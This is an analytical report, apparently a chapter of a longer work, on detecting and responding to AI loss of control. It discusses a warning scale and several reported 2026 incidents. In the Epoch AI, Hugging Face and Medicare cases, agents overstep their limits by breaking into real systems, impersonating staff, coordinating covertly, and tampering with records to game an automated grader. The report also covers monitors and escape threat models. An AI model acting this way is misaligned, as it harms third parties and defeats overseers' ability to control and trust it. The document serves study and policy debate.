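In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposed a scale for tracking the danger. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrowed a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of major threats. It separates indicators, which are behaviours that would in theory signal a loss of control, from indications, which are documented cases of those behaviours. They list seven indicators:

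- scheming, or secretly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing to behave
- manipulating people
- deceiving them
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing a goal that looked right in training but turns out to be the wrong one elsewhere
- gradually drifting away from intended behaviour

They found cases of all seven in experiments, academic research and production, meaning everyday use by customers. The warning levels depend on where such cases occur and how often:

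- Level 0: no indicators observed anywhere.
- Level 1: indications only in research or controlled evaluations.
- Level 2: isolated production incidents, or several research findings on the same indicator.
- Level 3: multiple production incidents with a consistent pattern.
- Level 4: widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.
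- Level 5: control mechanisms have broken down, corrective measures fail and harm is happening at scale, with few ways to contain it.

A shared scale could give governments a common vocabulary before a crisis. But it measures how badly AI systems behave in general, so officials couldn't use it to determine whether a particular system has escaped. An escaped AI that had so far done no visible harm might not raise the level. Level 5 would fit a harmful escape, but by then there might be little time left to respond.

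Governments could also disagree about how to rate the same event on the same scale. The Hugging Face attack began in an evaluation, which suggests level 1, but it also involved falsified records, unauthorised access and damage to a real company, which belong at higher levels. A government reluctant to act could defend the lower rating while quoting the scale accurately.

The institute bases its case for acting early on the stakes. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5 per cent probability of the worst case should make loss of control a national priority. This argument supports preparing, which costs far less than shutting down data centres.

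### Looking from outside

Because developers hold so much of the evidence, some researchers have asked what people could find without them. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) applies open-source intelligence, which draws conclusions from publicly available information, to AI systems outside human control. It reports interviews with 14 specialists and lists 12 observable traces, rating each for how feasible it is to observe and how much it would reveal.

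The most direct sign of an escape would be an AI making unexpected outside connections or copying itself across machines. This evidence is valuable but hard to collect, and would become easy only if regulators gave investigators access to data that companies keep private. Investigators can already use public records of web addresses, security certificates and hosting, but these usually show only that a server exists and who hosts it, not what it is doing.

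Bollinger and colleagues put more confidence in monitoring traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models. An agent has to send a request to the model for every step of reasoning, so a strange pattern of requests could reveal it. This would help with a breakout or a misused account, but much less with a full escape. Another limitation is that the cloud companies hold the traffic data, but mostly other organisations are looking for dangerous AI.

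The specialists considered agents' output the most reliable behavioural clue. They look for agents that do far more than a task requires, or use state-level skill for a trivial purpose, as with the divorce records. They gave little weight to constant activity at inhuman speed because it is easy to imitate. Both clues help distinguish an AI from a human, but neither shows who controls the AI.

The third priority is collecting conversations that users post online. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, built a prototype called the Loss of Control Observatory, which searches these transcripts for scheming and deception. Bollinger and colleagues, whose expert adviser came from the same think tank, say it has documented hundreds of incidents. The Observatory can show that misbehaviour happens outside laboratories, and perhaps whether reports of it are growing. It cannot establish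 that an AI has escaped, because most of these conversations take place on a product that the developer is still running and can switch off. A user might also have coaxed the model into the behaviour, or edited the transcript before posting it.

Bollinger and colleagues describe open-source methods as complementary, unable on their own to detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. They had not tested their methods on a real incident, because nobody had confirmed one when they published on 23 June. The discovery of the wiki posts that September was close to what they had proposed. Volunteers found a great deal in public records, but months after the moderator had first seen it.

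### Epoch AI's website, October 2026

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI runs to test AI models. In October 2026 a research company called Trajectory Labs tested how agents would handle an impossible task. According to Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*, the company asked them for the official answers to ten FrontierMath problems that did not exist and told them repeatedly never to stop or give up.

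On 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website for administrators' passwords and private FrontierMath records. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* gives the fullest chronology. Epoch noticed and set up a way for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours Epoch received 36,411 requests at a decoy address and 487 messages, some from agents posing as real Epoch employees. Trajectory Labs discovered what its agents had done by rereading their transcripts, and told Epoch the next morning.

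The two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the site. On 23 October some agents recognised the copy and reached the real site again, despite further blocks. From 26 October Epoch consented to more experiments on its live site, which brought over 65,000 further requests. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026) reported that Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November. Trajectory Labs stressed that nobody had told the agents to break into anything or impersonate anyone, and admitted failings in its own procedures. Epoch AI's incident report, *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026), says that the agents accessed no private data.

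Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Epoch said that it had not independently verified this, so AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) recommends describing the agents as ones that, according to Trajectory, used Gemini. Epoch had the requests, their timing and hundreds of messages written by the agents, but these records did not establish which model the agents used. Agents running on another company's model might have left very similar records if given the same job.

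Nobody had a strong reason to dispute Trajectory's account, and Google could probably have checked it. If the agents reached Gemini through Google's own service, as the reports indicate, Google would have records of the requests. Matching those records to the times in Epoch's logs would provide the kind of independent evidence the sceptical government needed.

On the evening of 20 October, before Trajectory got in touch, Epoch's evidence was much like what an escaped AI would have left. Trajectory settled the matter within a day by saying the agents were its own. After a real escape, nobody could truthfully make that claim. But the absence of a claim would be weak evidence of an escape, because a careless tester who never reread the transcripts wouldn't come forward either.

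### The outages of November 2026

Epoch had real agents but was unsure whose they were. Three weeks later, millions of people experienced failures, and some wondered whether an AI had caused them. Microsoft's email service failed on 12 November. The next day, a communications fault led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to halt departures across the United States for nearly five hours, and airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights. JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had problems on 16 November.

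Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin made his remarks about "SI" that evening, about three hours after an unnamed technology expert had briefed him. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) explains that Mullin uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, on Trump's orders. The expert's theory concerned programs that write and repair their own code. Mullin said each repair has knock-on effects, like a change order on a house, and that older systems cannot keep up.

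So the theory was about software that companies had installed themselves, not an escaped AI. Bollinger and colleagues cite a similar incident in December 2025, when an Amazon coding agent, given a routine bug to fix, deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. But Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) points out that Mullin named no program and offered no technical evidence. He said only that the explanation "kind of makes sense".

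He gave three reasons for ruling out cyberattacks: nobody had claimed responsibility, officials saw no suspicious traffic, and they had found no "footprints" going in or out. The first would be weak evidence against an escaped AI, which might have no motive to claim responsibility. The lack of suspicious traffic and footprints would be evidence against an AI breaking into the FAA or a bank from outside, because it should leave the same kinds of traces as a human intruder. It would not be evidence against an authorised AI tool having broken something by accident.

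Investigators found more mundane causes. The contractor L3Harris had installed a router at an FAA radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, and the installation set off around 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The overload disrupted aircraft communications and radar at 17 of the FAA's 22 centres for en route traffic. JPMorgan Chase told Townhall (*Markwayne Mullin Addresses Fears of a Cyberattack*, 2026) that its software bug had affected only other banks' transactions with it. These were separate faults in unconnected systems, and Mullin called the incidents unrelated. A single AI causing all of them would have had to produce a different ordinary-looking fault each time.

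The FAA's explanation was still incomplete because investigators had not established why the installation caused the overload. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the router's manufacturer, said the equipment had worked as configured. The FAA also identified a possible second source at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas.

People who doubted the official account offered different explanations. Townhall's writer thought coincidence was the most likely explanation for the string of failures, but found the AI theory "especially convincing" for the FAA, which had greatly expanded an AI airspace-planning program called SMART three days before the ground stop. Outlook India reported that the ground stop was not linked to SMART. *AI as Americans Stock up and Prepare for Disaster*, a post on the blog seemorerocks (2026), claims that most of the public was being led to blame "rogue AI" agents. It cites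 no survey to support this, and itself blames AI in some less direct way.

The most determined doubter, mothersarms (2026), argues in *ARTEX, Anthropic and Microsoft* that the failures were attacks that governments will use to justify authoritarian laws. The essay fairly points out that, around 21 November, Microsoft had not published the final report it had promised for the 20th and the FAA had not announced a root cause. Microsoft and the FAA could each fill that gap with one publication. But mothersarms also finds it suspicious that every company blamed itself, so a detailed report from Microsoft admitting its own mistake would only add to that suspicion.

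## Did the AI breakouts of 2026 persuade people?

The July attack on Hugging Face is the best test so far of whether evidence of AI misbehaviour changes minds. Unlike the November outages, which had ordinary causes that some people would not accept, the attack had a very unusual cause, and within seven weeks the victim, the developer and two outside organisations had all published accounts of it. AI safety researchers call an AI incident short of catastrophe a warning shot if people expect it to change beliefs about the danger. They had been arguing for years about whether warning shots would actually change beliefs.

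### What people had predicted

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, thought that no event would settle the matter. His essay *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) starts from a 1968 psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students sitting alone responded to the smoke 75 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for students sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people in a group hold back because they fear looking foolish, even when they suspect a real fire.

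A fire alarm removes the fear of losing face. Yudkowsky, quoted in Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?*, observes that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. People obey it anyway, because everybody hears it and knows that nobody will lose face by leaving. Like the professor's announcement about Maine, the alarm creates common knowledge. Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI would have no equivalent, so experts would see many warning signs but keep looking to one another before reacting.

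Nate Soares, who was running the same institute in 2022, was more pessimistic. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, he argued that COVID-19 was about as strong a warning as people worried about research that makes viruses more dangerous could expect, yet the US government kept funding such research. He saw little reason to think that governments would do better with AI. Readers replied that perhaps nobody had tried very hard. One suggested lobbying the National Institutes of Health over the grant Soares had cited. Another looked up a group that campaigned for pandemic prevention and found a notice saying that its operations were on hold.

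In 2024, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, asked the narrower question of whether a company that caught its own AI trying to escape would stop using it. He doubted that it would. Staff who wanted to stop would face colleagues who called the behaviour a quirk of training, proposed to train it away, and pointed out that competitors would not stop. Engineers who had watched a model do strange things for months might well treat the escape attempt as another of them.

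A more hopeful contribution to the online discussion *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* argues that catching an AI undermining security measures in a way that only an escape attempt would explain could be enough to convince people. This would show both impressive abilities and bad intentions. The writer did not claim that such a case was likely to happen in time, and thought that tamer-looking ones would fail to convince.

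*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* offers a reason why the same event can alarm some people and not others. Its author was convinced by ChatGPT, but most of the persuading had happened beforehand, over years spent working out what such a system would imply about everything else. The essay lists several earlier warning shots that failed because even the experts could not agree on what was happening. As with the three governments, much depended on what people already believed. A warning shot could even backfire if people conclude that AI is very powerful and their country should have more of it.

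### From the intrusion to the admission

| Date (2026) | What happened | What the public could know about the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, which locks them out on the 13th | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | An autonomous AI agent system, using an unknown model |
| 19–20 July | An alert at OpenAI leads its staff to the connection with Hugging Face | No change |
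| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement | OpenAI's own agents, during a test of hacking ability |
| 27–29 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline and OpenAI adds details | Most of the steps in the attack |
| 5 August | OpenAI gives a talk at the Black Hat security conference | Agents had been leaving one another messages since May |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report; METR and Redwood Research publish theirs | About 700 agents took part, and their reasoning |

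Hugging Face quickly worked out that it was dealing with AI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded events, which the company analysed with its own AI, and attributes the campaign to an autonomous system. The company did not know whose system it was. It guessed at a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed, or a freely downloadable model without any, and reported the matter to the police. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, describes the incident as one of the first cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. Readers would naturally have assumed that a criminal was behind the agent.

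OpenAI also assumed that the intruder was someone else. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring flagged odd activity on an internal system. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had stolen them. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. Willison (2026), a software developer, calls this his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, his reconstruction of the Black Hat talk.

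The attribution rested on more than a confession. Two companies had separately collected records for different purposes, and the records matched. The sceptical government in the earlier example needed this kind of independent second piece of evidence.

The public still had few details about the incident. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more, including how the agent had rationalised its behaviour. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about the incident the day before. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) also noted that on 20 July, the day before it admitted the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had described pausing a different pre-release model after it got out of its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

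### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI let in two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of their access in unusual detail. OpenAI planned one two-day visit at the end of July, then invited them back twice in August after they raised questions about the data. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They read about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the chain of thought, and a dump of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

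They could not query the model mainly responsible, an unreleased research prototype that OpenAI had encrypted and shut away. They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to request data and rely on what OpenAI gave them. To test how complete the data was, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript that had produced each one. They estimated from this that they had a little over 90 per cent of the relevant activity on the message board.

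The main finding was how many agents were involved. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another on a message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part. Some acted as coordinators and assigned tasks to the others.

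The investigators also revised the account of the agents' motive. In July, Hugging Face had concluded, in a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier 2026), that the agent was trying to cheat on its test, and OpenAI (2026) had said that the models wanted the test's solutions. But the agents already had a way to work out the answers. They had read a research paper describing the test and concluded that an automated marker would also check how they had got each answer. According to Wijk and colleagues, most of the attack was an attempt to learn how that marker worked in order to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have handed in their answers on the first night.

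Hundreds of agents that spend days working out how to corrupt the marking, and share the results, are closer to what safety researchers fear than an agent that takes a shortcut by stealing an answer key. Even on 26 August the published accounts differed in emphasis. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still gives looking up solutions online as a primary driver, but acknowledges that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right answer.

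Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all those the investigators had identified as leading coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspected that an outside process had killed the agents but could not identify it. If the agents had kept running, the attack on Hugging Face might have been much worse.

### The sceptics

Some people suspected that the whole incident was a publicity story. The suspicion had some basis, since an accident that shows how powerful a company's software is can help sell it. OpenAI's statement of 21 July called the incident unprecedented, credited its models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, and closed by encouraging security teams to apply for access to them.

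People with no reason to help with such a story supported the physical facts, and some of that support came before August. Hugging Face had announced the attack and called the police before anybody connected it with OpenAI. Willison's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) pointed out that JFrog, which makes the software the agents first broke through, had published a list of eight security flaws and credited OpenAI with finding them. The security company HiddenLayer, which has its own products to sell, went through more than 500 files that the agents had left in public places and described them in *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*. Hundreds of corporate security chiefs reviewed the *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, which states flatly that no human directed the attack. A hoax would have needed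 all of them to be fooled or complicit. The suspicion that OpenAI exaggerated what the incident meant is harder to dismiss, because that is a matter of judgement.

A different group accepted that the agents were responsible but objected to the word "rogue". They argued that OpenAI had given a hacking test to software capable of hacking, with the usual safeguards off, so it was unsurprising that the software hacked something. Dubach wrote in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI", and asked readers to distinguish between what the models did, what the system around them permitted, and what Hugging Face had confirmed. This was a strong position in July, and OpenAI's own description of models "hyperfocused" on solving the test seemed to support it.

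The August reports damaged the claim that the agents were following instructions. Each agent's instructions allowed it to attack one piece of software through one specified flaw and warned that the agent would fail if it used any other route. Wijk and colleagues found agents reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was out of scope, and unethical, before joining it. OpenAI quotes one that decided it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. These refusals would be hard to explain if the instructions had called for the attack.

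A weaker form of the objection still holds, because although the agents did not do what OpenAI asked, they did much of what it had trained them to do. OpenAI had trained the prototype to persist and to work with other agents. It also found that attempts to probe systems for ways of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had then rewarded those attempts. The test made things worse, because 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Few agents gave up, because nothing had taught them that giving up was acceptable.

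Many security practitioners thought the real lesson was that the sandbox was badly built. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends isolating whatever executes code, and describes the attacker's speed and autonomy as new but its techniques as old. One reader in an online discussion of the incident asked why OpenAI hadn't simply disconnected the agents from the internet. The agents needed to install software for their tasks, and the internal system that supplied it had an outside connection.

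The August reports conceded most of what the critics had said on this point. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and getting forbidden internet access. After the outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the software store that the agents had taken over and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face. The company had tools that checked agents' chains of thought for signs of trouble, but was not running them on this test. OpenAI says the current version of these tools would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke in. It also says agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

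OpenAI's one defence was that the agents got out through weaknesses nobody had known about, which JFrog's list of flaws supports. The critics were still mostly right about the cause, but we can infer little from that about the danger. People can cite the same pages of OpenAI's report to argue that the danger is smaller than it looks, because ordinary precautions would have stopped the agents, or that it is larger, because one of the best-funded companies in the field didn't take them.

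### How independent was the investigation?

Some readers doubted the inquiry itself. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a forum post about the findings, complained that OpenAI had imposed extremely restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes.

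OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove anything that was not already public. It allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so the rest are paraphrased. The investigators certified that, apart from omissions they had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted that, while editing, they had kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other companies from letting investigators in. The investigation's scope did not include whether the behaviour was part of a pattern or how it had arisen in training.

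The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to AI assistants running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that these assistants tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described a plainly malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. When the investigators asked another to check this account, it replied that the account might make the act sound too worrying. The investigators caught no deliberate lies, but were not confident that they would have noticed one.

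These weaknesses affect some conclusions much more than others. The evidence that agents broke into Hugging Face comes from Hugging Face's records, files that anybody could download and JFrog's repairs, as well as from OpenAI. The evidence for how many agents there were and why they acted comes almost entirely from transcripts that OpenAI selected and supplied. A government that distrusted OpenAI could reasonably accept that the break-in happened and reserve judgement on the motive.

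### Which predictions held up

OpenAI faced Shlegeris's question twice. In June and early July, only OpenAI knew that its agents were misbehaving. It let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, and it resumed testing within days of finding the agents in control of its software store. These decisions seem to support Shlegeris's view, but he had imagined a company that understood what it had caught. The people leading OpenAI's response thought they were fixing a security hole, and didn't know about the message board or what it meant.

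By 21 July OpenAI had an outside victim and a public admission to make, and this time it halted some of its work for weeks. It blocked the hacking test completely. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the prototype's family of models, and on 25 July it stopped training the prototype and its derivatives. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for its latest models intended for release. On 26 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, though some other research was slowly resuming under tighter controls.

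Those who hoped a breakout would persuade people had said it would take an AI that was both very capable and unmistakably trying to escape. The Hugging Face incident met only the first condition. The agents defeated real security, but they did it to pass a test, and hardly anybody claims that they wanted to be free of OpenAI. The hopeful had expected tamer incidents like this one to fall short of persuading people.

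Yudkowsky's essay holds up better than it might first seem to. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and for the world, which is about as close to an official alarm as a company can give. Everybody in the industry heard it and knew that the others had. If embarrassment had been the main thing holding people back, this should have removed it. But a fire alarm also works because people have agreed beforehand to leave the building when it rings. No such agreement existed for AI. Security firms repaired their sandboxes, Amodei proposed that everybody slow down, and by September the American president was calling the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

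Soares was writing about governments, and a few months is too short to judge whether he was right. The effect of COVID-19 on research rules only started to become clear years after the emergency ended.

The people whose views changed most had already spent years thinking about the danger. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* gives the personal view of Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators. When she started investigating, eight days after OpenAI's admission, she assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, that reports of agents leaving notes were garbled, and that the agents had wanted the answer key. All three assumptions were wrong. She also had not expected agents to sacrifice their own tasks to help others or to tamper with records of their work. She now sees the incident as more than halfway from the cheating of early 2026 to an AI takeover that would start with the AI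 company itself. She thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside a company, and she doubts that the world will get another warning this clear.

Not all of her readers agreed with her. One listed several ways an AI might seize power and thought that most of them would not be available within six months. Another suggested that "rogue" was the wrong idea, since an AI trying very hard to finish a task might find it useful to hide information or influence its examiner. Neither disputed the facts in the report. By the end of August, specialists were arguing almost entirely about danger, and they largely no longer disputed that the breakout had happened or that AI agents were responsible.

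### Fear of AI and belief in an event

Neither this agreement among specialists nor polls about AI in general show whether the breakouts persuaded the public. Americans were uneasy about AI long before the breakouts. In June 2025, half of the 5,023 adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults two months later, 71 per cent were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77 per cent worried that people would use it to stir up political chaos. Both of these could happen without an AI doing anything on its own initiative.

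High or rising worry after July 2026 would therefore not show that the breakouts had persuaded anyone. A poll can detect their effect only if the same organisation asked a similar sample the same question before and after. Even then, a poll from late September would also reflect the news about agents probing government websites, the chief executives' warnings and the mid-term campaign. By then, a respondent who had heard Trump say "HOAX" and Jeffries say "very real" could answer a question about the danger of AI by choosing between the two politicians, without having heard of Hugging Face.

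A question about the event would have to be more specific, for example whether the respondent believes that OpenAI's agents broke into another company without a person directing them. The answer might not match how frightened the respondent is of AI. The security practitioners who blamed the sandbox would say yes, but might add that they were not especially frightened. An illustrator who has lost work to image generators might be very frightened and have no opinion about the break-in.

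After an escape, a government that wanted people to put up with closed data centres would need them to believe that this particular escape had happened. General fear of AI would help at first, as a higher starting probability helped the worried government in the earlier example. But that fear also makes false alarms easier to believe, and it may have helped spread the theories that AI caused the November outages.

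### How far a breakout stands in for an escape

In several ways Hugging Face was an easy case. The developer, OpenAI, admitted responsibility within two days of the decisive alert. It had the transcripts, so investigators could read the agents' reasoning, and it could stop the agents by stopping the test. Even so, on 29 July, nine days after it had begun shutting things down, OpenAI found another version from the prototype's family still running on its own machines.

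The agents also made little effort to hide from people. Wijk and colleagues found that their tampering with records was aimed at the automated marker. Cotra thinks they could easily have covered their tracks from human investigators if that had been the goal. Even with all these advantages, a full account emerged only 46 days after the attack began, and the official version of the motive changed in the meantime.

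The affair most resembled an escape from 16 to 20 July, when Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it but not whose system it was or whether anybody was in charge of it. Its best guess was an attacker using a model without safeguards. That guess was corrected when two companies happened to find the same stolen credentials on their lists, which was possible only because OpenAI was still running the agents and had raised an alarm about them. A copy running on rented servers would have set off no alarm at OpenAI. Hugging Face would have gone on looking for a criminal, and most governments would have believed there was one.

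## Who might deny or hide an escape, and why?

OpenAI settled much of the argument over the Hugging Face attack by admitting that the agents were its own. After a full escape, the developer might again be the first to know, but it would have stronger reasons to say nothing. Governments and victims would have their own interests, and some would gain by falsely announcing an escape.

### What a developer gains and loses

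A developer that announced an escape could expect lawsuits, investigations, lost customers and perhaps an order to stop work. It would also have to say that it couldn't switch the AI off. Breakouts are much less damaging to admit, yet companies have a mixed record of disclosing them. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reports that AI companies often disclosed them weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. OpenAI did not publicly discuss the posts on the German wiki until Reuters had written about them, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. It then conceded that it needed to be more open, and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. On 16 September it published a disclosure framework, promising to err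 towards openness "even when significance is uncertain".

Other people accuse the companies of exaggerating the danger instead. David Sacks, an influential AI adviser to Donald Trump, blames a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the alarm. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and to the growing threat from open-source AI. Companies could gain commercially from exaggerating. Sceptics saw advertising value in OpenAI's July statement, and talk of dangerous models can lead to rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

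That logic applies to general warnings about AI but works badly for a specific escape, because the company would be telling customers and courts that it had lost control of its most valuable product. So a developer's admission of an escape deserves more trust than its general warnings, and its denial deserves less.

How much a denial should lower the estimated chance of an escape depends on the developer. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company would deny an escape in 95 of 100 cases where none had happened and in 70 of 100 cases where one had. Its denial multiplies the odds of an escape by 70/95, or about 0.74. The undecided government, whose estimate was 51 per cent after it saw the server records, would lower it only to 44 per cent, still above its threshold of 40. If the company were honest enough to deny only 10 real escapes in 100, the same denial would lower the estimate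 to 10 per cent. A company that promptly discloses small incidents is therefore also better able to calm people when a rumour is false.

### The Medicare portal

The best-documented delay happened in Australia, where in June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Nobody involved denied it, but the prime minister's office did not hear about it for three months. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them.

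OpenAI had given the agent a harmless research task, which *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, in Dinheiro Vivo, describes as finding public spending on medicines for skin diseases in communities in the state of Victoria. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the portal, which the agency Services Australia runs, and got in.

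OpenAI discovered the breach only after the Hugging Face attack prompted it to review billions of past training and evaluation runs. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. The Australian government still did not know about it in early September, when its deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met Sam Altman in California to discuss working together on AI, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) recounts.

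OpenAI gave notice at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, by email to an address for public reports of security flaws. The company wrote that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, and had read parts of internal files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. Dinheiro Vivo reported in October that the agent had looked at credentials, and the two accounts have not been reconciled.

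Services Australia's staff first saw the email the following afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox. They started validating it after the weekend. On 15 September they confirmed the weakness, rated its impact "low", told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and took the portal offline. On 19 September Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, had her staff tell the prime minister's office.

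For the first 54 of the 92 days between the breach and that call, nobody seems to have known about the breach. Only OpenAI knew for at least the next 29 days. For the last nine, the Australian government also knew, but only part of it.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said the 29-day delay happened because the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the organisations affected. He said it had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". On the obscure inbox, KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as saying that staff saw a technical situation and looked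 for technical counterparts. Kwon's account may well be true, but a company that was hiding something would also have said nothing for those weeks and could later have given the same explanation.

According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon also agreed the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. That counts in the company's favour, but it also means the Australian government depended on a foreign company to tell it that an AI had been inside its systems, even though it had its own server logs and intelligence agency.

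The victims had reasons to keep quiet too. On 18 September, one of Gallagher's staff worried that OpenAI might publish first. The agency's head of cybersecurity, Garrett McDonald, replied that he would seek an agreement that OpenAI make nothing public without mutual consent. A briefing for the minister that day called the breach low impact but sensitive because of media coverage of AI incidents. The agency was still checking its logs, so asking for time was reasonable, but a government could make the same request to bury an incident.

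Nobody had told the AI Safety Institute, the Australian body that tests AI models. McDonald said on 19 September that the initial work had focused on verifying the breach and repairing the damage "from a cyber incident perspective". The minister's adviser wanted the institute told because "we will get asked when they were advised". Not telling the institute probably did no harm in this case. But after an AI escape, a security team that treated the event as an ordinary intrusion would fix the vulnerability and move on without asking whether the AI was still running somewhere and who could stop it.

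OpenAI has since begun reporting hacks faster. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, because it now monitors models in real time during tests. Kwon also said it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide and was spending over $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data for more incidents. But that data consists of OpenAI's own records, which would not cover a copy running elsewhere.

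### The lawsuits

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, became the first state official to sue OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks. The suit makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and allowing agents into other people's systems. The second is that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning it endangers a considerable number of people. Bonta wants the court to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose $2,500 for each proven violation. No court has ruled on the claims.

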